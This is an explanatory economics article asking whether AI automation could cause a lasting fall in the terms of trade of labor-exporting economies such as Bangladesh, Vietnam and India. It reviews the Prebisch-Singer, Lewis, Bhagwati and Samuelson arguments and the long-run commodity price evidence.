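# Could AI Cause a Lasting Fall in the Terms of Trade of Labor-Exporting Economies?

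## What are the terms of trade, and what would a lasting decline mean?

A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. When the ratio falls, the same quantity of exports buys fewer imports. David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill treated the ratio, with reservations, as a sign of how much a country gains from trade. For the past 75 years economists have disputed whether it falls steadily for countries that export farm products and minerals. The claim that it does is called the Prebisch-Singer hypothesis, after Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer, the two United Nations economists who put it forward in 1950.

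Artificial intelligence raises a similar question about a different set of countries. A labor-exporting economy is one whose exports of goods and services consist mainly of the work of relatively low-paid people, such as sewing garments, assembling phones, writing software or providing customer support. (The term does not refer to countries that send migrants abroad.) Foreign buyers buy from these economies because people there do the tasks for less than people in richer countries would. If machines and software come to do the same tasks for even less, the price of the work could fall and stay low.

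### Three ratios and one example

The net barter terms of trade are the export price index divided by the import price index, usually multiplied by 100. "Terms of trade" without a qualifier always means this ratio. Suppose that over some years a country's export prices fall from 100 to 80 and its import prices fall from 100 to 90. The ratio falls from 100 to 80 / 90 × 100 = 88.9. Imports got cheaper, but export prices fell further, so the money from exporting one shirt now buys a little under nine liters of imported fuel instead of ten.

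That figure is for one unit of exports and doesn't account for how many units the country sells. The income terms of trade, which are the net barter terms of trade multiplied by export volume, measure what a country's total exports can buy abroad. The Reserve Bank of India also uses this name, but the United Nations Statistics Division's *Monthly Bulletin of Statistics Online* calls them the "purchasing power of exports". In the example, export volume has to grow by 12.5% (90 / 80 = 1.125) before the country can import as much as it used to. If volume grows more than that, the country can import more than before despite the worse prices. The economist Prabirjit Sarkar therefore notes in the encyclopedia entry *Terms of Trade* that a fall in the net barter terms may even be desirable if export volumes expand enough.

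The single factoral terms of trade, unlike either of these ratios, take account of how much work goes into a unit of exports. They are the net barter terms of trade multiplied by productivity in the export industries, and they measure what an hour of export work buys abroad. The economist Jacob Viner coined the term in *Studies in the Theory of International Trade* (1937). Viner had all the factors of production in mind, but later economists often use labor productivity alone because they want to know about income per head. If output per hour rose by 30% in the example, the single factoral terms of trade would be 88.9 × 1.30 = 115.6. Each hour would produce 1.3 times as many shirts, and each shirt would buy 0.889 times as much, so an hour of work would buy 15.6% more than before, even though the net barter terms of trade had fallen by 11.1%.

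### Two events behind the same prices

In Mill's example, Germany learns to make its export good more cheaply, the price falls, and the terms of trade turn against Germany. As Viner recounts, Mill did not conclude that Germany would be worse off, even if Germans consumed none of the good themselves. An exporter does lose, however, if its terms of trade fall far enough to outweigh the productivity gain. If productivity rises by 30%, an hour of work buys more imports than before only while the net barter ratio, starting from 100, stays above 100 / 1.3, or 76.9.

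Suppose instead that a country's customers find another way to get the work done, such as an automated sewing line close to their shops or a program that answers their customers' emails. The country has to cut its prices to keep its orders. Export prices fall to 80, import prices happen to fall to 90, and the ratio is again 88.9. This time productivity in the export industries has not changed, so an hour of work there buys 11.1% fewer imports.

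| Index (start = 100) | The exporter became more productive | Others can do the work more cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Export prices | 80 | 80 |
| Import prices | 90 | 90 |
| Net barter terms of trade | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| Output per hour | 130 | 100 |
| Single factoral terms of trade | 115.6 | 88.9 |
| Export volume (assumed) | 130 | 90 |
| Income terms of trade | 115.6 | 80.0 |

The volumes are assumptions. An important one is that foreign buyers take all the productive exporter's extra output, so total hours of work stay the same. If they take only 10% more, hours fall by about 15%, the country's total exports buy slightly less than before (97.8), and the 15.6% gain applies only to the remaining hours. Where many people are short of work, the single factoral terms of trade can therefore improve while the export sector supports fewer families. The figure also doesn't measure how the gain is divided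 within the country. An hour of sewing may buy more abroad while the seamstress's wage stays the same and the factory owner keeps the difference.

Prices alone are not enough to tell whether exports became cheaper because of lower costs at home or weaker demand abroad, but quantities help. Viner reasoned that prices and quantities tend to move in opposite directions across a country's products when costs at home change, and in the same direction when foreign demand shifts. Falling prices with falling volumes therefore suggest weaker foreign demand. The cause may be a new competitor or machine, though an ordinary recession in the customer countries has much the same effect for a year or two.

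With AI both events can happen at once, because the exporter and its customers can buy the same tool. Suppose AI lets programmers in Bangalore and their rivals everywhere finish 30% more work per hour. If competition passes the whole saving on to buyers, the price of a finished program falls from 100 to 76.9 and an hour of programming earns what it did before. The exporter then gains only from cheaper imports. With import prices at 90, the hour's earnings buy 11.1% more. If the tools improve the customers' own staff faster than the exporter's, or replace the purchased work outright, the price drops further and an hour of programming earns less than before. Much of the later argument depends on that difference in speed.

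### Four exporters

Bangladesh fits the definition of a labor-exporting economy most closely. Its Export Promotion Bureau counted $48.00 billion of goods exports in the fiscal year from July 2025 to June 2026 (Ajker Patrika, 2026). Ready-made garments made up $38.70 billion of that (The Daily Ittefaq, 2026), or about 81%, and roughly half of the garments go to the European Union. Bangladesh Bank, the central bank, has a lower figure of $43.2 billion for goods and counts another $7.2 billion of services (Manab Zamin, 2026), which makes services about a seventh of all exports.

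Vietnam's exports used to look more like Bangladesh's than they do now. In 2025, garments and textiles made up 8.3% of its $475 billion of goods exports and footwear 5.1%, while computers and electronic parts made up 22.7% and phones 11.9%, according to the General Department of Customs' *Statistics of Main Exports by Month* (2026). From January to May 2026, computers and electronics rose to 26.1% and garments fell to 7.0%, the department reported. Foreign-owned firms ship nearly four-fifths of Vietnam's goods exports.

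Vietnam's electronics exports count as labor exports because much of what Vietnam adds to them is assembly. The parts come from abroad. Materials and machinery for production made up 94.1% of Vietnam's imports in the first eleven months of 2026, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam posts third consecutive monthly trade surplus* (2026). For an assembler, a small change in the terms of trade can come with a large change in what the work earns. A phone exported at $100 might contain $80 of imported parts. If its price falls to $95 and the parts cost the same, the export price has fallen by 5%, but the amount left to pay for local work and capital has fallen by 25%, from $20 to $15.

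India and the Philippines export a larger part of their labor through services delivered over computer networks. UNCTAD's *Digital services exports are growing fast* defines digitally deliverable services as those that suppliers can provide remotely over such networks, and reports that they account for 56% of the world's services exports. The bank ING estimates that India's software services exports equal about 5.2% of its GDP, and that business services exports, such as accounting, engineering and research, equal another 3.3%, according to Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026). The software trade earns around $205 billion a year and supports some 5.8 million workers. India also exports refined fuel, medicines and machinery, so it fits the definition of a labor-exporting economy less neatly than Bangladesh does. The Philippines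 sells similar services, with more of a focus on call centers and back-office processing, and also assembles and tests electronic components. ING economist Deepali Bhargava groups the two countries as places where people fear for outsourcing, but thinks the fear is premature.

The least developed countries, the UN's list of the poorest, have little of this trade to lose. Digitally deliverable services make up only 16% of their services exports, against about 61% in developed economies. Their share of world services exports was 0.6% in 2025, as Down To Earth (2026) reported from the same UNCTAD study. UNCTAD worries that AI may automate the routine tasks through which newcomers have usually entered the market. A price index would not capture this loss, because a country that never begins to export these services has no export price for them.

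Standard terms-of-trade statistics are weak even for countries that already export labor. DataHub's *Net barter terms of trade index (2000 = 100)*, a copy of the World Bank's series, is based on unit values for goods, according to its notes. A unit value is the value of a category of shipments divided by its quantity, so it changes when the mix of products changes. If a factory switches from cheap phones to expensive ones, the unit value rises even if no phone changes in price. The index also excludes services, so a 20% fall in the price of Indian software would not affect it.

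### Why remittances stay outside the ratio

All four countries also receive large sums from citizens who work abroad. When a Filipino nurse in Riyadh sends money to her parents in Manila, the transfer doesn't pay for a Philippine export, because she sold her work inside Saudi Arabia. It therefore has no export price that could go into the numerator.

The American economist Frank Taussig tried to include such payments by proposing the gross barter terms of trade, the physical quantity of imports divided by the physical quantity of exports. He illustrated the measure with American wheat and German linen. At market prices, ten bushels of wheat exchange for 10.4 yards of linen. The United States ships 10.25 million bushels, but 1.25 million of them are a compulsory tribute that Germany does not pay for. The United States therefore receives only 9.4 million yards, and the gross ratio drops to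 ten bushels for about 9.2 yards with no change in either price. Remittances raise the ratio for the country receiving them, because extra linen arrives without any wheat being sent in return.

Viner thought the idea misleading in practice and sided with Gottfried Haberler, who wanted economists to allow for one-way payments separately. Trade statistics do not distinguish a gift from a loan, the repayment of an old debt or payment for services that customs does not record. If only India's goods were counted, the imports paid for by its software exports would look like gifts. Remittances still matter, because a country that receives them steadily can keep importing when its export prices fall. Whether AI will also lower migrants' earnings depends on wages in the host countries.

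### A dip, a drop and a trend

After falling from 100 to 88.9, the terms of trade may return to about 100 within a few years (a temporary dip), stay near 88.9 (a one-time permanent drop), or keep falling (a continuing downward trend). The last two are lasting declines because the ratio does not recover.

Europe's terms of trade fell severely in 2022, when gas and oil prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to Brookings' *What is the terms of trade, and how is it calculated?*, Europe's dependence on imported energy meant a net transfer of income abroad and a sharp slowdown. Gas prices later fell far below their peak. Europe could borrow or draw on savings to keep spending steady until prices recovered, which is the sensible response to a temporary fall. A poor country often cannot, because lenders pull back just when it needs them. It then has to cut imports, which idles factories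 in an economy like Vietnam's, where nearly all imports are materials and machines for production. So even a temporary fall can do lasting damage to a poor country's output after its prices have recovered.

Borrowing is the wrong response to a permanent drop in the terms of trade, because the lost income does not come back. The country is poorer by a fixed proportion and has to adjust, usually through a cheaper currency and lower spending on imports. Bangladesh exported $50.4 billion of goods and services in 2025-26. At unchanged volumes, a fall in its terms of trade from 100 to 88.9 would cut the imports those exports could buy by about $5.6 billion a year, more than three-quarters of what all its services exports earn. Dollar debts add to the loss, because repaying $1 billion takes 100 million shirts at $10 each but 125 million at $8. Once the country has absorbed the loss, its growth can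 continue at the old pace from a lower level.

A continuing decline in the terms of trade slows the growth of what an hour of work can buy. A ratio that starts at 100 and falls 1% a year stands at 90.4 after ten years, 77.8 after 25 and 60.5 after 50. If output per hour in the export industries grows by 3% a year, an hour of work still buys about 2% more imports each year. If output per hour grows by only 1%, an hour buys no more than it did at the start. After a one-time drop, garments may still be a good industry for a government to train people for, but under a continuing decline each new factory will sell at worse prices than the last one, so the case for moving into other products gets stronger every year.

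A country's terms of trade can recover even if the price of its old product does not, because the country can move into other products. The falling share of garments in Vietnam's exports is an example. A country with four-fifths of its goods exports in one industry would have to shift much more of its exports to do the same.

Which of the three paths AI might cause depends on the technology as well as on the market. If a program takes over a fixed set of tasks and its cost then settles, the price of that work should fall once and stay there. If the cost keeps dropping and the program takes over more tasks, the price would keep falling until people stop selling the work. These two paths are hard to tell apart in the early years, because a trend of 1% a year moves the terms of trade by only about 5% in five years, and an ordinary swing in the price of fuel or cotton can hide that. Statisticians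 have more than a century of data on commodity prices and still disagree over whether those prices contain a trend.

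## Why might a country's export prices fall for good?

A fall in export prices lasts as long as its cause does. In May 1950, Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer each published in English an explanation for a lasting fall (Toye and Toye, 2003, *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis*). In its usual form, their hypothesis concerns only the prices of raw materials relative to manufactures, so it has little bearing on a country that sells shirts or software.

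*The Terms of Trade for Commodities since the Mid-19th Century* (Ocampo and Parra-Lancourt, 2010) separates two claims that Prebisch and Singer had combined. In the goods version, prices fall for commodities and for anything else that people buy little more of as they get richer. In the country version, prices depend on where the work is done and fall for everything that poor countries produce, so a Bangladeshi shirt would lose value for much the same reason as Brazilian sugar. Later economists added causes that fit neither version neatly.

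### Demand that grows more slowly than income

Households spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. Singer applied this pattern, known as Engel's law, to world trade. Suppose incomes in the importing countries grow by 3% a year, their demand for imported food grows by 1.5%, and the exporters' harvests grow by 3%. The exporters can then sell the extra food only at lower prices. Technology also pushes down the prices of raw materials, because factories learn to replace them with synthetics and to waste less of them.

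Some countries specialize in goods for which demand grows slowly as incomes rise. In 1954 the economist Harry Johnson worked out that these countries must either grow more slowly than their customers or accept falling prices, as Ocampo and Parra-Lancourt recount. Prices fall further if buyers respond weakly to a lower price.

Prices therefore need not fall if supply grows slowly enough. W. Arthur Lewis, a Saint Lucian economist who later won a Nobel prize, tried to calculate the limit. In his retrospective essay *Development Economics in the 1950s*, he recalls settling on about 85% of the growth rate of industrial production in rich countries. If their factory output grew by 4% a year, exports of primary products could grow by about 3.4% a year without falling in price.

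Most of this argument, which is about goods, does not carry over to labor-intensive exports. People and firms tend to spend more on phones, software and accounting as they get richer. Clothing is a more doubtful case, since it is a necessity like food. The part about saving materials might carry over. A program that lets a bank buy fewer hours of clerical work to run its accounts resembles a process that makes a can with less tin.

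### Wages that rise in booms and hold in slumps

Prebisch believed that productivity had grown faster in industry than in farming and mining. If prices had followed costs, manufactures would have become cheaper relative to raw materials, but British trade prices from the 1870s to the 1930s seemed to show the opposite.

Prebisch (1950) uses invented numbers in *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems* to show how uneven income growth can lower the relative price of primary products. Output per person rises by 20% in primary production and by 60% in industry, and both contribute equally to finished goods. If nobody's income rises and prices fall in line with costs, a unit of primary products buys 16.7% more finished goods than before. If incomes instead rise by 20% in primary production, matching productivity, but by 80% in industry, that unit buys 6.7% fewer finished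 goods than before. Primary producers then have 20% more to sell but can buy only 12% more, while industrial producers can buy 68% more.

Prebisch used the business cycle to explain how industrial incomes could rise faster than productivity. In a boom, raw material prices rise faster than those of finished goods, which passes some of the industrialists' profits to primary producers. Firms in the industrial countries also compete for workers, and unions push for raises, so part of the profit turns into wages. In a slump, profits fall easily but wages do not. The firms then push harder to lower the prices they pay for materials, and the cut falls on plantation and mine workers, who rarely have unions. Raw material prices fall more in each slump than they rose in the boom. Prebisch did not think that unions on the plantations would solve this. If wages there held firm too, unsold stocks would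 pile up in the industrial countries, factories would cut production, and demand for raw materials would shrink until incomes fell anyway.

The argument also depends on closed borders. Prebisch noted that if workers had been free to move, high American wages would have drawn in many of them and the pay gap would have narrowed.

The weakest premise in Prebisch's argument is that productivity grew faster in industry than in farming and mining. The United Nations study he relied on had almost no productivity data for the poorer countries, so it inferred the difference from the faster rise of living standards in the industrial ones. But if industrial incomes rose by more than productivity, as Prebisch held, living standards are a poor measure of productivity. If farms and mines in fact improved faster than factories, the falling price of their output would look more like Mill's example of Germany,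 which sells its goods for less because it produces them for less.

Prebisch's mechanism is based on how labor markets work in rich and poor countries, so in principle it could apply to garments or call centers as well as to copper. But it depends on strong wage bargaining in the rich countries, and unions in most of them are weaker now than in 1950, so it applies only in part.

### Singer's move from goods to countries

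In *The Terms of Trade Controversy and the Evolution of Soft Financing*, written more than thirty years after his 1950 paper *The Distribution of Gains between Investing and Borrowing Countries*, Singer conceded that he had mixed arguments about demand with arguments about market power. He also thought he should have avoided the phrase "terms of trade", because he had meant more by it than a ratio of prices. He had not claimed that a falling ratio proves a loss of welfare. Proving that would have required factoral terms of trade, for which he had no data.

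By 1971 Singer had followed the economist Charles Kindleberger in shifting the emphasis from types of commodities to types of countries. His reflections, published as *The Distribution of Gains Revisited* (1975), also brought technology into the argument. Joseph Schumpeter, who had taught Singer in Bonn, held that whoever makes a new and sophisticated product earns close to a monopoly profit. Singer applied this to countries, arguing that those that do most of the world's research keep introducing products that few others can make, while the rest compete with many other producers. He therefore widened his claim to say that simple manufactures from developing countries, like raw materials, should lose value against advanced manufactures from industrial countries.

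The change undermines part of Singer's own early advice. In 1950 he recommended that poor countries move into industry, mostly to replace imports, since exporting manufactures seemed a long way off for them. Bangladesh and Vietnam have since become exporters of manufactures. If the country version is right, a country that moves from jute to T-shirts still faces falling export prices. To escape them, it has to keep moving into products that its rivals cannot easily copy.

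### Workers at a fixed wage

Lewis asked why sugar was so cheap. Output per acre had about tripled in 75 years, which he thought no other major industry had matched, yet sugar workers still went barefoot and lived in shacks, while wheat workers had some of the highest living standards in the world.

Lewis (1954) argues in *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* that a sugar worker's wage depends on what the worker's family could grow at home, not on productivity in sugar. As long as small farms have more people than they need, an estate can hire as many workers as it likes by paying each a little more than a farm produces per person. That fixed wage then sets the price of whatever the workers make.

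One of Lewis's examples is about manufactured goods, so it applies directly to a labor exporter. In the rich country, a day's work produces five units of food or five units of cotton goods. In the poor country, it produces one unit of food or three of cotton goods. The poor country exports cotton goods, and its daily wage is one unit of food because that is what a day of farming yields. Three units of cotton goods therefore cost one unit of food.

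Now let productivity in the poor country's cotton mills double, so that a day's work produces six units. The wage is still one unit of food, so the price of cotton goods halves and the rich country's buyers get the whole benefit. In terms of the ratios defined earlier, the net barter terms of trade fall from 100 to 50, output per hour rises from 100 to 200, and the single factoral terms of trade stay at 100. If instead the poor country's farms double their yield per worker, the wage doubles and so does the price of cotton goods. Lewis concluded that workers in such a country gain only from higher productivity in subsistence farming, and that "all other increases in productivity are lost in the terms of trade". (He allowed that they also gain as consumers when they buy the export good themselves.)

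Several conditions have to hold:

- There must be a reserve of workers willing to come at the fixed wage. Once it runs out, wages rise.
- Employers must compete, so that they earn only the normal rate of profit and cannot keep the savings.
- The export must not need a scarce natural resource. Lewis excepted minerals, and perhaps cocoa, which grows well only on particular land.
- Neighboring countries must have spare workers too. If wages rise in one country alone, capital moves to the next.

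Exporting under these conditions still brings the country jobs and tax revenue, and building more factories helps use up the labor reserve sooner. In this model, workers miss out on a gain but do not become poorer.

In the early 1980s, Ronald Findlay and Lance Taylor built Lewis's idea into models of the world economy, in which a "North" with ordinary labor markets trades with a "South" that has surplus labor. Productivity gains in the North raise wages there, while productivity gains in the South lower its export prices by the same proportion. The South's technical progress is in effect exported, as Ocampo and Parra put it in *The Terms of Trade for Commodities in the Twentieth Century*. This is the clearest form of the country version because the result doesn't depend on what the South produces.

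Sewing fits Lewis's conditions much better than software does. A garment factory can recruit from villages, but a programmer's alternative is another graduate job, where pay can rise. Lewis's argument would also apply to software if far more graduates looked for such work than could find it, because employers would then not need to share the savings from better tools with them.

### Growth that makes the exporter poorer

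In Lewis's model, the buyers take the whole gain. Jagdish Bhagwati (1958) showed that they can take more than the whole gain, leaving the exporting country worse off, an outcome he called immiserizing growth. A country expands its output, the extra exports push down their price, and the country loses more from the lower price than it gains from the extra output.

Suppose a country exports every shirt it makes and raises its output by 30%. If foreign buyers take only about 5% more shirts when the price drops by 10%, selling all the extra shirts requires a price cut of about 41%, and 130 shirts then bring in 23% less than 100 did.

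Bhagwati's test applies to two countries and two goods, with full employment and growth in only one country. He first finds the fall in the terms of trade that would exactly cancel the benefit of growth. Then he asks whether, at those prices, the rest of the world would supply as many imports as the growing country wants. If it would not, imports become dearer still and the country ends up poorer than it began. For small changes, the condition for this is

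(C/M) · ε + (Y/M) · σ + γ + r < 0

Here C is the country's consumption of the kind of good it imports, Y is its own production of that good, and M is the amount it imports. When the good's price rises, ε measures how readily consumers buy less of it, and σ measures how readily home producers make more of it. The share of the extra output, at unchanged prices, that competes with imports is γ. Finally, r is the elasticity of foreign demand for the country's exports (the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases for each 1% fall in price) minus one.

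Since ε and σ are positive, the sum can be negative only if γ or r is. A negative r means that foreign demand is inelastic (its elasticity is below one), so a lower price brings in less money. A negative γ means that growth in the export industry draws workers and capital away from industries that compete with imports. Suppose a country consumes 120 units, of which it imports 100 and makes 20, and that ε and σ are both 0.2 and γ is 0.1. The first three terms add up to 0.38, so growth makes the country poorer only if the elasticity of foreign demand is below 0.62.

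Few single exporters face demand that weak. If Vietnam cuts the price of its shirts, people buy more shirts, and Vietnam also wins orders that would have gone to other countries. Pryor (2007), in *Immiserizing Growth As Seen By Bhagwati, Samuelson, And Others*, finds that cases of immiserizing growth are relatively rare. Surplus labor makes them rarer still, because an export industry that hires idle workers does not have to draw workers from other industries. And a country large enough to depress its own prices can avoid the loss with a tax on exports.

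The danger is greater for a group of countries. When many of them expand the same industry together, none can grow by taking orders from the others, so the market has to absorb the extra output. Economists call the mistake of assuming that what works for one country will work for all of them the fallacy of composition. An export tax does little to help here either, since a country that imposes one alone loses orders to those that do not. Bhagwati's mechanism depends on how buyers respond to the price and on the expanding exporters' combined share of the market, so it is not limited to poor countries or raw materials.

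### Progress in someone else's country

In each case so far, the exporters' own expansion or productivity growth plays some part, but Paul Samuelson's case requires no change in the exporting country. He wrote *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists Supporting Globalization* (2004) in answer to colleagues who assured Americans that the country as a whole must gain from outsourcing. His example has two goods, 100 workers in the United States and 1,000 in China. An American worker can make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2, and a Chinese worker can make 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. Everyone spends half their income on each good. When the two countries open to free trade, the United States makes only good 1, China makes only good 2, and incomes double in both.

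Samuelson then considers two improvements in China's technology. In one, Chinese workers become four times as productive in good 2, which China already exports. In the other, they become sixteen times as productive in good 1, which the United States exports.

| Case | US income per head | Chinese income per head | Price of the US export in units of the Chinese export |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.50 | 0.05 | – |
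| Free trade | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| China improves in its own export | 2.00 | 0.20 | 4.00 |
| China improves in the US export | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

China gains equally from either improvement in its productivity, but the first doubles American income and the second halves it. In the second case, China no longer needs what the United States sells, so trade stops and American income falls to its level without trade, even though American productivity has not changed. Samuelson calls the loss permanent, meaning that it lasts as long as the new technologies apply. World income still rises in this example, from 200 to 250.

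In Samuelson's example where China becomes more productive in its own export industry, its terms of trade fall to a quarter of their old level. China still gains, but only because its customers spend a fixed share of their income on its product. Samuelson points out that with less elastic demand, China can end up poorer than before the improvement, as in Bhagwati's model.

Halving a country's income takes extreme numbers, which Samuelson says he chose for drama. But the loss does not depend on trade stopping. In a version with three goods, China takes over the production of a good that both countries used to make, trade increases, and the United States still loses. The model assumes that everyone finds work again, so the whole loss takes the form of lower real wages. It also holds everything else constant, but a real country can improve its own technology or develop a new export. In this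 model, free trade cannot leave a country worse off than no trade at all, so the country can lose at most what it had gained from trade. Those gains are large for a small economy that imports its fuel and machinery.

Samuelson had in mind bank clerks in South Dakota whose jobs answering customers' calls moved to an office in Bombay. The model does not depend on which country is rich. If the bank installs a program in New York to answer the calls, Bombay is in the position South Dakota was in. An Indian call center is then selling a service that its customer can now produce itself, and no export tax will restore the price.

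### Which causes reach garments, phones and software?

The explanations based on surplus labor, immiserizing growth and progress abroad apply most directly to labor-exporting economies, because none of them requires the export to be a crop or a mineral. But they predict different paths for the terms of trade.

| Cause | Depends on | Reaches labor-intensive exports? | Path of the terms of trade |
|---|---|---|---|
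| Slow growth of demand | The type of good | Little, perhaps clothing | Falls while supply outgrows demand |
| Wages that resist cuts in rich countries | The type of country | In part | Steps down with each slump |
| Surplus labor | The type of country | Yes, sewing and assembly above all | Falls with each gain in export productivity, until the reserve of workers runs out |
| Immiserizing growth | Buyers' response and the exporters' share of the market | Yes, if many exporters expand together | Falls while exports expand |
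| Progress abroad in the same product | Where the progress happens | Yes, for any product | Drops with each new technology |

A labor exporter could face more than one of these at once. If sewing robots in Europe lower the price of shirts, Bangladeshi factories have to match it, but they can cut pay only so far. In Lewis's model, factories draw on a reserve of workers at a fixed wage, already close to what a farm provides, so a large enough drop in the price closes factories instead. A software firm has more room to cut its engineers' pay, so incomes there can fall before jobs disappear.

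A continuing decline would require a series of inventions of the kind Samuelson described, arriving faster than the exporter can find new things to sell. Samuelson thought such a series could keep reducing a country's gains from trade, but he considered so dramatic a pattern unlikely.

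## Did primary commodities really lose value against manufactures?

Prebisch and Singer were explaining a fall in the prices of primary commodities relative to manufactures that they knew mainly from British trade statistics. Because Britain imported food and raw materials and exported manufactures, a 1949 United Nations study used its import prices to represent primary commodity prices in general and its export prices to represent those of manufactures, and divided the first by the second. This ratio is the inverse of Britain's terms of trade, so every gain for Britain counted as a loss for the countries that sold it food and raw materials.

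Prebisch printed the ratio as averages over a few years at a time. These are most of his figures:

| Period | Manufactures that a fixed quantity of primary commodities could buy (1876–80 = 100) |
|---|---|
| 1876–80 | 100 |
| 1881–85 | 102.4 |
| 1891–95 | 90.1 |
| 1901–05 | 84.6 |
| 1911–13 | 85.8 |
| 1921–25 | 67.3 |
| 1931–35 | 62.0 |
| 1936–38 | 64.1 |
| 1946–47 | 68.7 |

By the 1930s, a country had to sell almost 59% more primary commodities, such as sugar or copper, to buy the same manufactures. But the fall in relative commodity prices was uneven. The ratio of commodity prices to manufactures prices fell 14% between the late 1870s and the eve of the First World War, or less than half a percent a year. It then dropped from 85.8 to 67.3 across the war years, for which the table has no entry. This drop accounts for more than half of the total fall up to 1936–38, and the ratio was higher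 in 1946–47 than in 1921–25.

### British prices and cheaper shipping

Critics objected that Britain was only one industrial country. Two World Bank economists, Enzo Grilli and Maw Cheng Yang, compared Prebisch's figures with other records in *Primary Commodity Prices, Manufactured Goods Prices, and the Terms of Trade of Developing Countries* (1988). In Prebisch's data, commodities lost value against manufactures at a trend rate of 0.95% a year from 1876 to 1938. In W. Arthur Lewis's price indexes, which drew on the exports of several countries, the trend was a fall of 0.46% a year from 1871 to 1938, about half as fast.

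Critics also pointed to shipping costs. British customs valued imports on arrival, including shipping, and exports on departure, without it. Suppose a ton of wheat costs $80 in Buenos Aires, a British machine costs $100 in Liverpool, and shipping either one costs $20. If shipping costs halve, the wheat lands in Britain at $90 instead of $100, and the British figures show a 10% fall in the price of wheat against machines. But Argentina's terms of trade have improved along with Britain's, because the Argentine exporter still receives $80 and now pays $110 for the machine instead of $120, so a ton of wheat buys 9% more machinery than before.

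Freight costs fell sharply in the 19th century, so the objection applies mainly to the part of Prebisch's series before 1914. Ocampo and Parra-Lancourt traced the prices of individual commodities back to 1865 and found that they rose relative to the prices of manufactures in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. Their series has the same flaw as the British one, because the surviving commodity prices mostly include freight. But cheaper freight pushes such a series down, which makes the rise they found stronger evidence that commodities gained value.

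Other records give different results. Grilli and Yang divided The Economist magazine's commodity index by Lewis's prices of manufactures, which Ocampo and Parra-Lancourt also used for these years, and found a fall of 0.48% a year from 1870 to 1900. In *Long-Run Commodity Prices, Economic Growth and Interest Rates*, Harvey, Kellard and colleagues (2016) built an index of 23 commodities that starts in 1650. They found a downward trend until the early 1820s, no trend for the next fifty years, and a downward trend again from the early 1870s to the mid-1940s. That last period includes the drop after the First World War, however. The evidence for a 19th-century decline is therefore weak, and most of the argument is about the 20th century.

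### How the Grilli-Yang index works

Grilli and Yang wanted market prices rather than one country's customs values, so they collected yearly dollar prices from 1900 to 1986 for 24 internationally traded non-fuel commodities. They weighted each commodity by its share of the group's world exports in 1977–79, when the 24 made up 54% of world trade in non-fuel commodities. Pfaffenzeller, Newbold and Rayner list the weights in *A Short Note on Updating the Grilli and Yang Commodity Price Index* (2007), which include 12% for timber, 10.3% for coffee, 8.1% for wheat, 5.9% for copper and 0.2% for jute.

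To get a relative price, Grilli and Yang divided this index by the manufactures unit value index (MUV), which tracks the dollar value per unit of the manufactures that industrial countries export. The United Nations series behind it has gaps around the two world wars, which Grilli and Yang filled with estimates from American and British trade prices. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the ratio:

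ln(commodity prices / manufactures prices) = α + β · t

Here t is the year and β is the average proportional change per year. For commodities without fuels, β is −0.0059, a fall of 0.59% a year, or about 40% in total by 1986. With coal and oil included, the fall is 0.52% a year, or about 36% in total. When they replaced the MUV with American wholesale prices of manufactures, the fall for commodities without fuels was almost the same, at 0.57% a year. They concluded that Prebisch was right that commodities had lost value against manufactures but had greatly overstated how fast.

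The average combines very different trends. Cereals lost 0.68% a year against manufactures, and farm products other than food, such as cotton and rubber, lost 0.82%, partly because synthetic materials replaced them. Coffee, cocoa and tea gained 0.63% a year. Metals lost 1.7% a year until about 1941 and then gained 0.5% a year.

The measured decline also depends on how the prices are averaged. An ordinary weighted average gives a large influence in the early years to products that later became much cheaper. Take two products with equal weights, both priced at 100 in 1978. If one cost 400 in 1900 and the other cost 25, their ordinary average falls from 212.5 to 100, a drop of 53%, although one price fell to a quarter and the other quadrupled. Their geometric average, the square root of the two prices multiplied together, stays at 100. Pfaffenzeller and colleagues published both versions of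 the index. Deflated by the MUV, the ordinary index fell by 55% between 1900 and 2003 and the geometric one by 38%.

Poor countries' terms of trade depend on more than commodity prices, because these countries buy and sell many other things. Grilli and Yang estimated that after the Second World War a 1% fall in the relative price of non-fuel commodities went with a fall of only about 0.28% in the net barter terms of trade of developing countries that did not export oil. On that estimate, the 40% drop in commodity prices would have cost them about 11%. Grilli and Yang thought the link had probably been stronger before the war. South Korea, which imported raw materials and exported manufactures, gained when commodities became cheaper. For the group as a whole, export volumes grew by almost 6% a year between 1953 and 1983, so its income terms of trade rose 5.3% a year while its net barter terms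 fell about 0.6%.

### Better machines at higher prices

Prebisch regretted that his price indexes left out the improving quality of manufactures. If a tractor costs twice as many tons of wheat as it did in 1920 but does twice the work, the farmer still gets as much tractor work for each ton of wheat. Statisticians who treat the whole price increase as inflation will record a fall in the value of wheat against tractors.

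With prices in logarithms, a deflator that overstates the yearly rise in manufactures prices makes the trend in the relative price too low by the same amount. The Grilli-Yang trend for non-fuel commodities would therefore disappear if the true price of manufactures had risen 0.59 points a year more slowly than the MUV.

The economists Irving Kravis and Robert Lipsey produced estimates of about that size, which Grilli and Yang reviewed. One estimate concerns unit values, which rise when exporters shift to more expensive models. Unit values rose by 153% between 1953 and 1977, while an index that Kravis and Lipsey built from actual prices rose by 127%, a difference of about 0.45 points a year. They also adjusted the prices of American machinery and transport equipment for quality, and found that improvements accounted for about a quarter of the price increase from 1953 to 1976. If the same share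 applied to all manufactures, the MUV would have overstated inflation in those years by about 0.65 points a year, and commodities would have gained about 14% on manufactures instead of losing 2%.

Grilli and Yang did not accept that extension. Machinery probably improved faster than chemicals or cloth, and American machinery faster than other countries' machinery. Up to 1972, the price index and the unit values had risen almost equally, by 41% and 46%. The gap opened during the first oil shock and the move to floating currencies, and Kravis and Lipsey had complete prices only up to 1975. Tea, rubber and cotton also improved, which the commodity index misses because it follows one grade of each. Grilli and Yang therefore concluded that quality may have magnified the decline, but that nobody had shown it explained the whole decline. That still seems fair, though the true decline is probably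 smaller than 0.59% a year.

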